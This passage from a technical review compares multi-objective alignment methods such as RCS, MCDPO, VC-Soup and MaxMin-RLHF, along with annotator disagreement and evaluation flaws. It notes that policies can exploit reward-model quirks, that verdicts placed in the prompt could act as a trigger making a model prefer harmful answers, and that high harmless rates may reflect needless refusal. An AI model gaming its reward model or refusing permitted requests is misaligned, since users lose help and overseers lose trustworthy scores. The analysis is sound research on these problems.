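The two methods differed in more than their data. MCDPO adds a module that processes the verdicts, and when generating an image it steers away from what the model would produce for a losing verdict. A version with both additions, trained on the human verdict alone, averaged 73.5, compared with 66.7 for ordinary DPO. About half of MCDPO's gain over ordinary DPO could therefore come from these additions rather than from the separate verdicts. It would be fairer to compare MCDPO with a filter that has the same additions.

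### What carries over to text

The loss itself is easy to adapt to language models, because the verdicts can go in the prompt, much as stated weights do in prompt conditioning.

It is less clear that the results would carry over to text, because the conflicts in the image data were mild. Aesthetic scores were almost unrelated to the other scores, with correlations between −0.07 and 0.11, so an image could often score well on all of them. In text, helpfulness and harmlessness conflict much more strongly, so a request for a response that wins on both may be impossible to meet, as with RiC's target scores.

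Learning from conflicting pairs alone should also be harder with two values than with five. If the only values are helpfulness and harmlessness, the more helpful answer in every conflicting pair is also the more harmful one. The model then has no data that separates "more helpful" from "more harmful", and no example of an answer that is better on both values. With five values, an answer can be better on any two and worse on a third, so the model can learn to tell the values apart. A developer working with two values would therefore probably need consistent pairs as well. This argument is the author's own, and no experiment in the paper tests it.

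Putting verdicts in the prompt also creates a safety problem that hardly arises with aesthetics. Under the verdict "win on helpfulness, lose on harmlessness", the ideal model's reward is helpfulness *minus* harmlessness, so training would teach the model to prefer harmful answers whenever the prompt contains that verdict. A developer could stop users from entering the verdict, but anyone with a copy of the model's parameters could still use it.

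### What an ordinary reward model averages over

The second objection to filtering is that it discards information about how people weigh the values. Suppose 70 of 100 people choose A in the first pair above, and 35 choose C in the second. If they all agree on the scores and apply their weights consistently, 35 of the 100 have a helpfulness weight between 0.375 and 0.667. A few more such pairs would show how the weights are distributed across the population. Filtering removes these pairs because it keeps only those on which every weighting agrees.

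Keeping contested pairs does not preserve this information if the pairs are then used to train an ordinary reward model. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2023) found that when the data omit something that influenced the choices, such as who made them, such a model ranks answers by the *Borda count*. This voting rule scores each option by the average number of other options it beats per ballot.

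A short derivation shows why. Suppose people compare every pair of answers to a prompt equally often, and let $p(a \succ b)$ be the share who prefer $a$ to $b$. At the best-fitting Bradley–Terry rewards, the derivative of the loss is zero, which gives

$$\sum_{b \ne a} \sigma(r_a - r_b) = \sum_{b \ne a} p(a \succ b)$$

for every answer $a$. The right-hand side is the Borda count. Adding $\sigma(0) = 0.5$ to both sides makes the left-hand sum run over all the answers, and that sum rises with $r_a$. So a higher Borda count always means a higher reward.

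This can produce a surprising ranking. In the earlier example of a risky request with three possible answers, 60% of people might put 0.75 of the weight on helpfulness while the other 40% put 0.1 on it.

| Answer | Score for the 60% | Score for the 40% | Average score | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.8 |
| Careful help | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.0 |
| Comply in full | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.49 | 1.2 |

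Full compliance has the lowest average score but the highest Borda count, so the reward model ranks it first. Votes don't record strength of preference, so the majority's slight preference for full compliance over careful help outweighs the minority's strong objection.

Cleaner labels would not fix this, because everyone in the table already picks the answer they score higher every time. If people instead chose with the randomness of the Bradley–Terry model, those with a slight preference would split almost evenly, and the shares would partly reflect how strong their preferences were. Careful help would then come first with the scores in the table.

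Distributional preference learning replaces the single score with a distribution of scores for each answer. Ideally, careful help would get a narrow distribution around 0.7, and full compliance a wide one from 0.1 to 0.75. A cautious developer could then judge answers by the low end of the distribution, which favours careful help. Siththaranjan and colleagues report that this made reward models trained on a mix of helpfulness and harmlessness judgments less likely to prefer jailbroken answers.

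The method can suggest where people disagree, but not why. If careless raters flip choices at the same rate everywhere, every distribution should widen, and an answer people actually disagree about should still stand out. But estimating the widths takes many comparisons. In the example, all three pairs split 60 to 40, and three numbers can't determine three averages and three widths.

### Protecting the worst-served group

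A developer who knows how people differ still has to decide what to do about it. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, propose judging a model by the group it serves worst. They sort raters into groups with similar preferences, learn a reward model $r_u$ for each group $u$, and train the policy on

$$\max_\pi\ \min_u\ \mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

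In the example, this objective chooses careful help, which gives both groups 0.7. If careful help were not an option, and we ignore the penalty for moving away from the starting model, the best policy under this objective would refuse half the time and comply otherwise, which gives both groups 0.5. Always refusing would give the majority 0.25, and always complying would give the minority 0.1.

Chakraborty and colleagues report better results for minority groups without a loss for the majority. That is possible when training can find an answer that works for both groups, like careful help. When it can't, some users do worse, and the rule ignores how many. If the cautious group were 1% of users, the policy would still refuse half the time, and scores for the other 99% would drop from 0.75 to 0.5. The rule also requires comparing one group's scores with another's, but choices alone do not put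 them on a common scale.

Grouping people has its own drawbacks. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the usual approach as clustering annotators by demographics or inferred preferences and fitting one reward model to each cluster. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) builds preference pairs by marking the answer most members of a group chose as preferred and the others as rejected, even those a large minority chose, so majority rule returns within each group. The same study found that identical amounts of data and training produced different gains for different groups, though it cautions that this alone does not prove unfairness.

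### Why raters disagree

How much it matters to keep conflicting pairs depends on why annotators disagree. *Diverging Preferences*, a 2024 study, sorted contested pairs by hand into four causes of disagreement: underspecified tasks, differences in answer style, refusals, and annotation errors. It found that most of the disagreements were not errors.

The study also found that ordinary reward models don't distinguish well between an answer that everyone prefers and one that a bare majority prefers. Language models used as judges also tend to pick one answer as better when people are split. A policy trained or tested against either may end up treating one side of a contested question as correct.

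*Counting on Consensus* (2026), which reviews measures of agreement, traces disagreement to ambiguous tasks, unclear guidelines and differing preferences. These causes need different remedies. Better instructions can resolve an ambiguous task, so removing the pair would waste a good prompt. But people with different tastes would still disagree under any instructions that let them express those tastes.

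### Experiments that train on disagreement

The most relevant test is *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which varies how developers handle disagreement and then measures the trained model. The study recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five answers to prompts about gender for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotyping and helpfulness, using a five-point scale. This gave 27,375 ratings of 1,761 prompt–answer pairs, with about three raters per pair.

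Raters differed on 85.3% of the pairs. That figure includes even differences between "agree" and "strongly agree", so it overstates serious disagreement. But carelessness is unlikely to explain most of these differences, because Ali and colleagues had removed about a quarter of their recruits with attention checks, minimum completion times and other quality controls.

Ali and colleagues then fine-tuned seven language models with DPO on the toxicity ratings, treating disagreement in five ways. GPT-4o-mini scored the toxicity of the resulting answers, and the team pooled the results across models. The author estimated the middle column from the sizes of the dataset.

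| Treatment of the ratings | Labels available | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average, rounded to the scale | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | at most 1,761 | −0.158 |
| First rater only | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Unanimous pairs only | about 260 | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues found that keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority vote did, and about six times as much as keeping only unanimous pairs. They conclude that disagreement between raters contains meaningful information and that preserving it makes models safer.

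The result for unanimous pairs is weak evidence for that conclusion because so little data remained, and a random sample of 260 ratings might have done no better. The result for averaging is more informative because it reduced toxicity by more than 1.5 times as much as using only the first rater, with the same number of labels. But averaging doesn't preserve disagreement, since ratings of 1 and 5 produce the same label as two ratings of 3, and Ali and colleagues report that it performed comparably to keeping every rating. So the experiment gives good support for using everyone's ratings, but much less for keeping them separate.

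Lower toxicity also doesn't show that a model represents people who disagree, because it could become less toxic by adopting the standards of the most easily offended raters. The experiment handled disagreement on one value at a time, so it does not test filters that remove conflicts *between* values.

Another of their experiments gives clearer evidence that disagreement reflects real differences. They trained separate models on equal numbers of ratings from different groups. Models trained on women's ratings were less toxic than those trained on men's, by 0.035. Models trained on liberals' ratings showed more emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', by 0.049, and models trained on White and Black raters' ratings differed by a similar amount, 0.046. If the disagreements had been pure noise, the models should have been roughly the same.

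These effects are small compared with the 0.242 from training on everybody. Ratings also varied widely within each group. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance, was only 0.33 to 0.44 for toxicity. Demographic groups would therefore be a crude way to record how people differ.

Ali and colleagues also trained on toxicity and emotional awareness together. Even with every rating kept, this reduced toxicity by 0.159, compared with 0.243 from training on toxicity alone. Emotional awareness did not improve significantly over training on either value alone.

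If the aim is to represent people, a better test is whether the model's answers vary the way theirs do. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a small Llama model on 1,506 multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys to match the share of people who chose each option, instead of picking the most popular one. On questions not used in training, the average distance between the model's distribution and the public's was 0.13, while the original model averaged 0.22 across the dataset.

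Making the model less confident may be enough to achieve part of that gain. Adjusting a single temperature setting to spread probability more evenly across the options reduced the distance to 0.17 without retraining. Training still did better, so the model had learned something about which options people choose. However, a version trained on answers from the game show *Family Feud* lost some of its creative ability. Survey questions also have a fixed list of options, and it is much harder to say what distribution of whole answers a chatbot should give.

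Studies of text classifiers give mixed results. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) tests classifiers that detect arguments with an unstated part. A classifier trained on the spread of labels found 70.6% of the implicit cases, compared with 60.8% for one trained on the majority label. But the two classifiers also had different training objectives, so the study does not isolate the effect of keeping disagreement in the labels.

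*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) reports less encouraging results. Its model learned to predict each annotator's label for hateful and offensive posts separately, then averaged the predictions. On posts where annotators disagreed, it was the least accurate of three models. But its confidence was a better guide to when it might be wrong, averaging 0.495 on errors near the boundary between the two labels, compared with 0.710 for the baseline.

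Accuracy can be misleading here, because a model that represents minority views well may score badly against the majority label. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026), a paper on the severity of cyberbullying, therefore scores its models against both the majority label and the full distribution of annotators' labels. Comparisons of filtered and unfiltered language models would also benefit from using both measures.

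### How defenders of filtering can reply

Some disagreement is label noise, but noise would have to be very common to explain the agreement rates. If every BeaverTails pair had a correct answer and two workers made independent mistakes, each would have to be wrong on a quarter of the pairs to produce the 62% agreement on helpfulness. Some of those pairs are probably near-ties, where mistakes are easy, but a quarter is a lot for people judging one value at a time. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites earlier research on offensive language that found low agreement does not necessarily come from poor annotation.

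Filtering by Reward Consistency is also a poor way to remove noise. It removes a carefully labelled pair if the values conflict, and keeps a carelessly labelled one if the chosen answer scores higher on every value.

A stronger reply is that a developer doesn't have to lose the prompts. Reward Consistency Sampling builds a new pair for almost every prompt, so the model still trains on difficult requests. This may be enough for a developer who wants one cautious, useful model, and the harmlessness results support it. But the new pair doesn't preserve the annotators' original choice. If they were split between a frank answer and a guarded one, a new pair in which a good guarded answer beats a poor one doesn't show how many of them preferred the frank one.

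Defenders can also cite the add-back test as a reason to keep a small share of conflicting pairs. Xu and colleagues call 5–10% a small amount and suggest that future work choose pairs by the nature of the prompt, so that the model sees inconsistent pairs mainly where a conflict is explicit. That seems better than choosing the mildest violations, since nearly consistent pairs provide little information about how people handle a hard choice. Choosing by prompt remains untested, and the 10% figure comes from one model and one dataset.

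The developer could also train the model only on consistent pairs and use the conflicting pairs to estimate how much weight people give each value. Estimating a few weights takes far fewer labels than training a model, so each conflicting pair could have enough raters to separate carelessness from real disagreement. The annotators' choices would then determine the balance between values without putting contradictory labels into the training loss. Unlike prompt conditioning and MCDPO, this approach would not try to teach the model to make the trade-off itself.

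## What comparisons of the trained models show

Most of the results so far come from experiments with different starting models, data and measures, so they can't be used to rank the approaches. Xu and colleagues, who proposed Reward Consistency, made the broadest direct comparison. They trained versions of one model using data selection, weighted rewards, stated weights and merging, and gave every version the same two tests. Their results compare the approaches only on what those tests measure.

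### How researchers score a model

*Reward-model scores* are the simplest measure. The trained model answers a set of test prompts, a reward model for each value scores the answers, and the researchers average the scores. This takes few resources, but the units are arbitrary, and a trained model can learn to exploit quirks of a reward model, which raises its scores without improving its answers.

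The *harmless rate* is the share of harmful requests that a model answers safely, according to a classifier. A model that refused every request would score 100%. The score also depends on what the classifier detects. Lu and Jiang scored harmlessness on PKU-SafeRLHF with a classifier for toxic language, and their starting model already scored 0.999. Such a classifier would probably rate politely worded instructions for making methamphetamine as harmless.

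The *win rate* is how often a judge, usually another language model, prefers a model's answer to a fixed opponent's. Xu and colleagues used the starting model as the opponent, so a model that had not improved would win about half the time. They told the judge, GPT-4o, to score only helpfulness, even if an answer was harmful. This separates helpfulness from harmlessness, but a dangerous answer can count as a win. Two models' win rates against the same opponent also don't show which of them would win a direct comparison.

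A *frontier plot* shows a method's average scores on two values at several weightings. If one curve lies entirely outside another, the outer method is better at every weighting. When the curves cross, researchers often compare their *hypervolume*. For two values, this is the area covered by rectangles that stretch from a reference point to each policy's pair of scores. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the result is sensitive to the reference point. For each value, Lee and colleagues set that point a tenth of the score range below the worst score of any tested method.

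In an invented example, method A always produces a policy that scores 0.7 on both values. Method B produces two policies to choose from, one scoring 1.0 on the first value and 0.3 on the second, and the other scoring the reverse.

| Measure | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume, only A and B tested | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Hypervolume, after adding a method that scores 0 on both values | 0.64 | 0.72 |
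| Average weighted score over all weightings | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Lowest weighted score at any weighting | 0.70 | 0.65 |

Adding a useless third method moves the reference point and reverses the ranking of A and B. The two weighted scores need no reference point, but A does better on one and B on the other, because B suits people with strong priorities while A suits those who want a balance. Lee and colleagues also report the gap between the best-served and worst-served weightings, but caution that it can be small just because a policy ignores the weights, as A does.

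### The direct comparison

Xu and colleagues combined 10,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF with 10,000 from UltraFeedback and trained a Llama 3 model for helpfulness and harmlessness at the same time. As in their earlier experiments, they measured the harmless rate on AdvBench and the win rate on AlpacaEval. Besides the methods already described, they tested MOD, which combines separately trained models' predictions of each next word, and GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that makes answers more likely if they score above the average for their prompt.

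| Method | Trains on new answers? | Harmless rate | Helpfulness win rate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 46.73 | 50.00 | 48.37 |
| DPO on the original pairs | no | 56.15 | 71.05 | 63.60 |
| Merging (DPO soups) | no | 60.38 | 67.32 | 63.85 |
| MOD | no | 67.30 | 68.32 | 67.81 |
| MODPO | no | 69.42 | 75.03 | 72.23 |
| MO-ODPO | yes | 95.00 | 69.06 | 82.03 |
| Weighted selection (RSDPO-W) | yes | 94.03 | 70.06 | 82.04 |
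| GRPO | yes | 90.19 | 74.03 | 82.11 |
| Reward Consistency Sampling (RCS) | yes | 96.34 | 77.01 | 86.67 |

RCS did best on both harmlessness and helpfulness. Its lead over MO-ODPO in harmlessness is too small to mean much, since the rates are consistent with a test of 520 requests and the lead amounts to only seven requests. Its 7-point lead over weighted selection in helpfulness is more convincing. The win rates are consistent with a test of 805 prompts, which makes that lead about three standard errors.

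The largest difference in the table is in the harmless rate, which is 56–69% for methods that train on existing pairs and 90–96% for methods in which the model writes new answers and reward models score them on both values. The table is weak evidence that selecting consistent pairs works better than weighting or merging, because the weighting and merging methods used different training answers. New answers may not be enough for every algorithm, since MODPO's harmless rate in the preprint was only 65% even with rebuilt pairs.

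### How much the consistency rule adds

The paper's abstract reports an average improvement of 23.07% over the original data. This figure is in percentage points, since the average score rose from 63.60 to 86.67. In the preprint, Xu and colleagues reported a smaller headline figure of 13.37, which came from training on one value after another.

Weighted selection works like RCS without the consistency rule, so comparing the two shows how much of the 23.07 points comes from that rule. Xu and colleagues treat weighted selection as the ablation.

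| Change | Harmless rate | Helpfulness win rate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the original pairs to weighted selection | +37.88 | −0.99 | +18.44 |
| From weighted selection to RCS | +2.31 | +6.95 | +4.63 |
| Total | +40.19 | +5.96 | +23.07 |

Training without the rule produced about four-fifths of the gain. Weighted selection produced nearly all of the improvement in harmlessness, and the rule produced all of the improvement in helpfulness.

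In the HelpSteer2 ablation, the rule had the opposite effect: it improved harmlessness but reduced helpfulness. The results probably differ because the version without the rule selected pairs differently in each experiment. On HelpSteer2, it chose pairs with the largest helpfulness gap and ignored harm. Here, it chose pairs with the largest weighted gap, so a big advantage in harmlessness could outweigh a loss in helpfulness. The rule excludes pairs that sacrifice either value, so it most helps whichever value the selection would otherwise neglect.

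The rule also helped in the team's other two-value experiments. Each cell gives the harmless rate and then the win rate.

| Experiment | Weighted selection | RCS | Gain in average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 95.00 / 65.34 | 95.76 / 78.88 | 7.15 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 70.76 / 58.13 | 80.76 / 61.98 | 6.93 |
| Llama 3, PKU-SafeRLHF prompts only | 94.50 / 57.80 | 98.07 / 62.36 | 4.07 |

Neither measure fell in any of the three experiments, which is fairly good evidence that the rule itself is useful. But the gain of 4 to 7 points is much smaller than the headline suggests.

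The 18.44-point gain from weighted selection has several possible causes. The new pairs contain different answers, have larger gaps, and come with scores on both values for every prompt. The learning rate may also have differed. Xu and colleagues list a rate of 0.0001 for the original UltraFeedback pairs and 0.00002 for the pairs rebuilt by RCS. If they used the same settings here, part of the gain over the original data could come from the lower rate. They don't list a rate for weighted selection, so even the 4.63 points may not come from the rule alone.

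### More values and harder attacks

Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison with truthfulness as a third value. They measured truthfulness by how much probability a model gives to the true answers on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

| Method | Harmless rate | Helpfulness win rate | Truthfulness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MODPO | 48.84 | 60.37 | 55.78 | 54.99 |
| DPO on the original pairs | 53.07 | 70.06 | 57.03 | 60.05 |
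| Merging (DPO soups) | 56.15 | 60.00 | 64.59 | 60.24 |
| Weighted selection | 87.88 | 71.05 | 66.19 | 75.04 |
| MO-ODPO | 91.73 | 68.19 | 67.45 | 75.79 |
| RCS | 92.30 | 74.90 | 68.89 | 78.69 |

RCS again led on every measure, though its lead over MO-ODPO in harmlessness was only three requests. Weighted selection accounted for 14.99 of the 18.64 points gained over the original data, again about four-fifths. MODPO did worse than plain DPO on all three values, possibly because of how the team set it up. One appendix says they split its weights equally, while another says they gave 0.9 to the main value. At 0.9, MODPO barely differs from DPO, so its results would be weak evidence about weighting in general.

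With conciseness as a fourth value, the RCS model reached a harmless rate of 99.23 and a truthfulness score of 71.85, but its win rate was only 64.84, about the same as the 64.34 for the model trained on the original pairs. Shorter answers may partly explain why the win rate wasn't higher. The RCS model's answers averaged 1,234 units in length, compared with 1,371 for the other model. Lu and Jiang cite earlier research that traced most of the reward gains from helpfulness training to longer answers. A judge that also favors longer answers would penalize a model for being concise.

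The results on WildJailbreak, a set of requests unlike those in AdvBench, are more informative about safety. RCS had a harmless rate of 66.50%, compared with 59.85% for MO-ODPO and 53.50% for weighted selection. Its lead over weighted selection was 13 points, up from 2 on AdvBench. A high AdvBench score is little guarantee of safety on other requests, since the RCS model scored 96% on AdvBench but answered a third of the WildJailbreak requests unsafely.

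Xu and colleagues also trained RCS with different weights for choosing the pairs. With 80% of the weight on harmlessness, the harmless rate was 97.50 and the win rate 71.05. With 80% on helpfulness, they were 93.84 and 78.75. The weights change the model, but within a fairly narrow range, and each setting needs its own training run. MO-ODPO can change its balance without retraining, but the team tested it only at equal weights, so this comparison doesn't measure that ability.

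### VC-Soup with three values

In *VC-Soup*, which merges models trained on consistent pairs, Xu and colleagues trained LLaMA2-7B for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty and compared the resulting models by scoring them with one reward model per value. The last column of their table averages the three scores. For MODPO the average is 0.588, but the paper prints 0.963.

| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Honesty | Average |
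|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | −0.269 | −0.518 | −3.242 | −1.343 |
| Honesty training only | 1.457 | −0.851 | 3.797 | 1.468 |
| Plain merging | 1.277 | −1.381 | 0.678 | 0.191 |
| MODPO | 2.605 | −1.579 | 0.737 | 0.588 |
| MVA | 2.106 | −0.018 | 0.159 | 0.749 |
| Weighted DPO losses | 1.776 | 0.455 | 2.038 | 1.423 |
| VC-Soup | 2.617 | 0.106 | 4.439 | 2.387 |

VC-Soup had the best average score across the three values, but the model trained on a plain weighted sum of DPO losses scored higher on harmlessness, at 0.455 against 0.106. If the other two values share the remaining weight equally, harmlessness must get more than about 82% of the weight for the weighted-sum model to score higher overall.

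The average depends heavily on the honesty scores. Across all models in the experiment, honesty scores varied by about 19 points, compared with about 4 for each of the other values. Honesty accounts for 83% of VC-Soup's lead over weighted losses. The large variation in honesty scores also explains why a model trained only for honesty has the second-best average, ahead of all but one of the methods designed to balance values.

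Rescaling the scores on each value so that the worst model gets 0 and the best gets 1 removes most of this distortion. VC-Soup still has the highest average, 0.91, but by a smaller margin. Weighted losses average 0.83 and MVA 0.78, while the honesty-only model falls to 0.72. VC-Soup is still weaker on harmlessness, so a developer who treats harm as a strict limit could reasonably reject it.

### When the graders disagree

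Xu and colleagues also had GPT-4 compare VC-Soup's answers with those of each baseline, one value at a time. On both Anthropic-HH and BeaverTails, GPT-4 preferred VC-Soup's answers to those of every baseline on every value. Its verdicts sometimes conflicted with the reward scores, as when models trained with weighted DPO losses had competitive scores but low win rates.

They suggest that the reward models and GPT-4 apply different standards, and that training with weighted losses may exploit quirks of the reward models while producing less natural answers. An example in the paper fits the second explanation. When asked how to get away with robbing a neighbour, the model trained with weighted losses wrote a rambling speech by a suspect demanding a lawyer, while VC-Soup's model suggested talking to the neighbour or seeking legal advice. The speech avoids helping with the crime but is nearly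 useless as an answer, though this is a single example chosen by VC-Soup's developers.

Xu and colleagues conclude that the disagreements reflect a mismatch between evaluation systems and don't undermine their ranking. That is reasonable for the comparison with weighted losses, because VC-Soup did well with both graders. But the disagreements make all the reward scores less trustworthy, including the honesty scores, for which the paper reports no GPT-4 comparison.

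GPT-4's judgments don't always match human judgments. In the Personalized Soups experiments by Jang and colleagues, GPT-4 favoured merging models, while human judges favoured stating the preferences in the prompt.

Some graders may also mix up the values they are supposed to separate. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained reward models on helpfulness, on harmlessness and on both. The models trained on both often did worse than the specialized ones. Tanwar and Atanasova also found neurons that promoted one value and often suppressed the other. A grader trained on both values might therefore mark down a helpful answer for reasons related to harmlessness, so separate graders are safer.

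### How far to trust the comparisons

A method has an unfair advantage if the same reward model selects its training data and grades its answers. The main Reward Consistency comparison largely avoids this because ArmoRM scored the training pairs, while Llama Guard 3 and GPT-4o graded the results. The risk is greater for VC-Soup, especially on honesty, where its advantage is largest. Xu and colleagues trained the honesty grader themselves and describe no other reward model for filtering on that value, so they may have used the same model for both.

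Neither paper measures needless refusal directly. A model that refused to explain how to kill a frozen computer process would not score lower on AdvBench, and AlpacaEval's general instructions would reveal the problem only if they included enough questions of that kind. This matters most for the methods with very high harmless rates, since their scores may come partly from excessive caution.

The papers don't report repeated training runs with different random seeds, so we can't directly tell how much the results would vary by chance. We can roughly judge the variation from testing alone by looking at the starting model's scores. Xu and colleagues used the same model, dataset and graders in the MVA paper and *VC-Soup*, yet the scores before training differ by 0.16 on helpfulness and 0.18 on harmlessness, probably because of the test prompts or how the model generated its answers. Methods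 tested on the same prompts should differ less by chance, but a lead of 0.1 or 0.2 still isn't convincing without repeated runs.

These models all have 3 to 8 billion parameters. A larger model might write good answers to risky requests more often, which would make consistent pairs easier to find, but it might also need those pairs less. OpenAI tested safe-completions on far larger models but didn't compare the method with filtering or merging.

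The developers of each method also ran most of the comparisons. They know how to tune their own method and have less reason to spend time on the others. Chen and colleagues compared RACO only with two methods that also learn from fixed pairs without reward models, so their results can't show whether correcting gradients works better than filtering. They released their code and the model checkpoints they considered safe, which would help another team test this.

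### What other teams have found

As of October 2026, no one seems to have independently replicated RCS or VC-Soup, or tested either on a much larger model, though research this recent is easy to miss. There is more outside evidence on MO-ODPO because several rival teams have used it as a baseline.

Results vary a lot between comparisons. MO-ODPO was one of the strongest baselines in the Reward Consistency comparison, but Lee and colleagues could barely get it to respond to the weights. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) reports that its own method, MI-EPO, achieved a better trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness than MO-ODPO, as scored by two public reward models.

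These results don't necessarily conflict, because the teams used different starting models, amounts of training and measures. MO-ODPO can score well at equal weights even if its answers hardly change when the weights change. But the good results for RCS and VC-Soup have so far come from the teams that designed them, and results might vary just as much when other teams test these methods.

### A fairer experiment

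A fair experiment would separate the data from the training algorithm, which most of these comparisons change together. A team could start with one model and one set of prompts, have the model write new answers once, and score every answer with the same reward models. It could then build four datasets of equal size:

1. The original pairs with their original labels.
2. The original pairs, relabelled by the weighted reward score.
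3. The pair with the largest weighted gap for each prompt, chosen from the original and new answers.
4. The pair with the largest weighted gap among the consistent pairs.

The team would train on each dataset with DPO, MODPO, RACO and merging. Comparing the models trained on datasets 1 and 2 would show the effect of the labels. Dataset 3 then adds new answers and larger gaps, and dataset 4 adds only the consistency rule. If MODPO reached a harmless rate near 95% on dataset 3, the data would explain most of its poor result in the Reward Consistency paper. If the rate stayed near 70%, the algorithm would be the cause.

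MO-ODPO and GRPO generate new answers throughout training, so they don't fit this grid. The team could run them separately, with the same limits on generated answers and total computation.

Each method should get the same amount of tuning and run at five or more weightings. The trained models should also end up equally far from the starting model, since one that has moved further may score higher just because it was optimized more strongly. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026) handles this by fixing the KL divergence instead of the penalty $\beta$. It also shows why models need testing the way people will use them. Its models did no better than standard ones when they gave a single answer, but had the better frontier when a reward model picked one of four answers.

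*Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) adds another useful control, sampling the values equally during training so that none dominates because it has more data.

The test prompts should include ordinary questions, plainly harmful requests, disguised attacks, requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, and innocent questions that sound dangerous. Separate graders should score each value, and none should have been used to select data or tune a model. People should check a sample without knowing which method produced each answer. Some of these people should care more about helpfulness and others more about harmlessness, so the team can see whether changing the weights gives each person a model they prefer.

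The tests also need to be larger. Detecting a rise in the harmless rate from 95% to 97% with 80% power takes roughly 1,500 requests per model if each model gets different requests, and fewer if they all answer the same ones. Each setting also needs several seeds, because adding prompts doesn't measure how much results vary between training runs. With four datasets, four algorithms, five weightings and five seeds, the grid has at most 400 runs, and fewer if merging reuses the same trained models at every weighting. Xu and colleagues needed 40 minutes to train on 10,000 prompts. At that rate, 400 runs would take about 11 days on one machine with eight GPUs. Many research groups could afford this and then repeat the most promising settings on a larger model.
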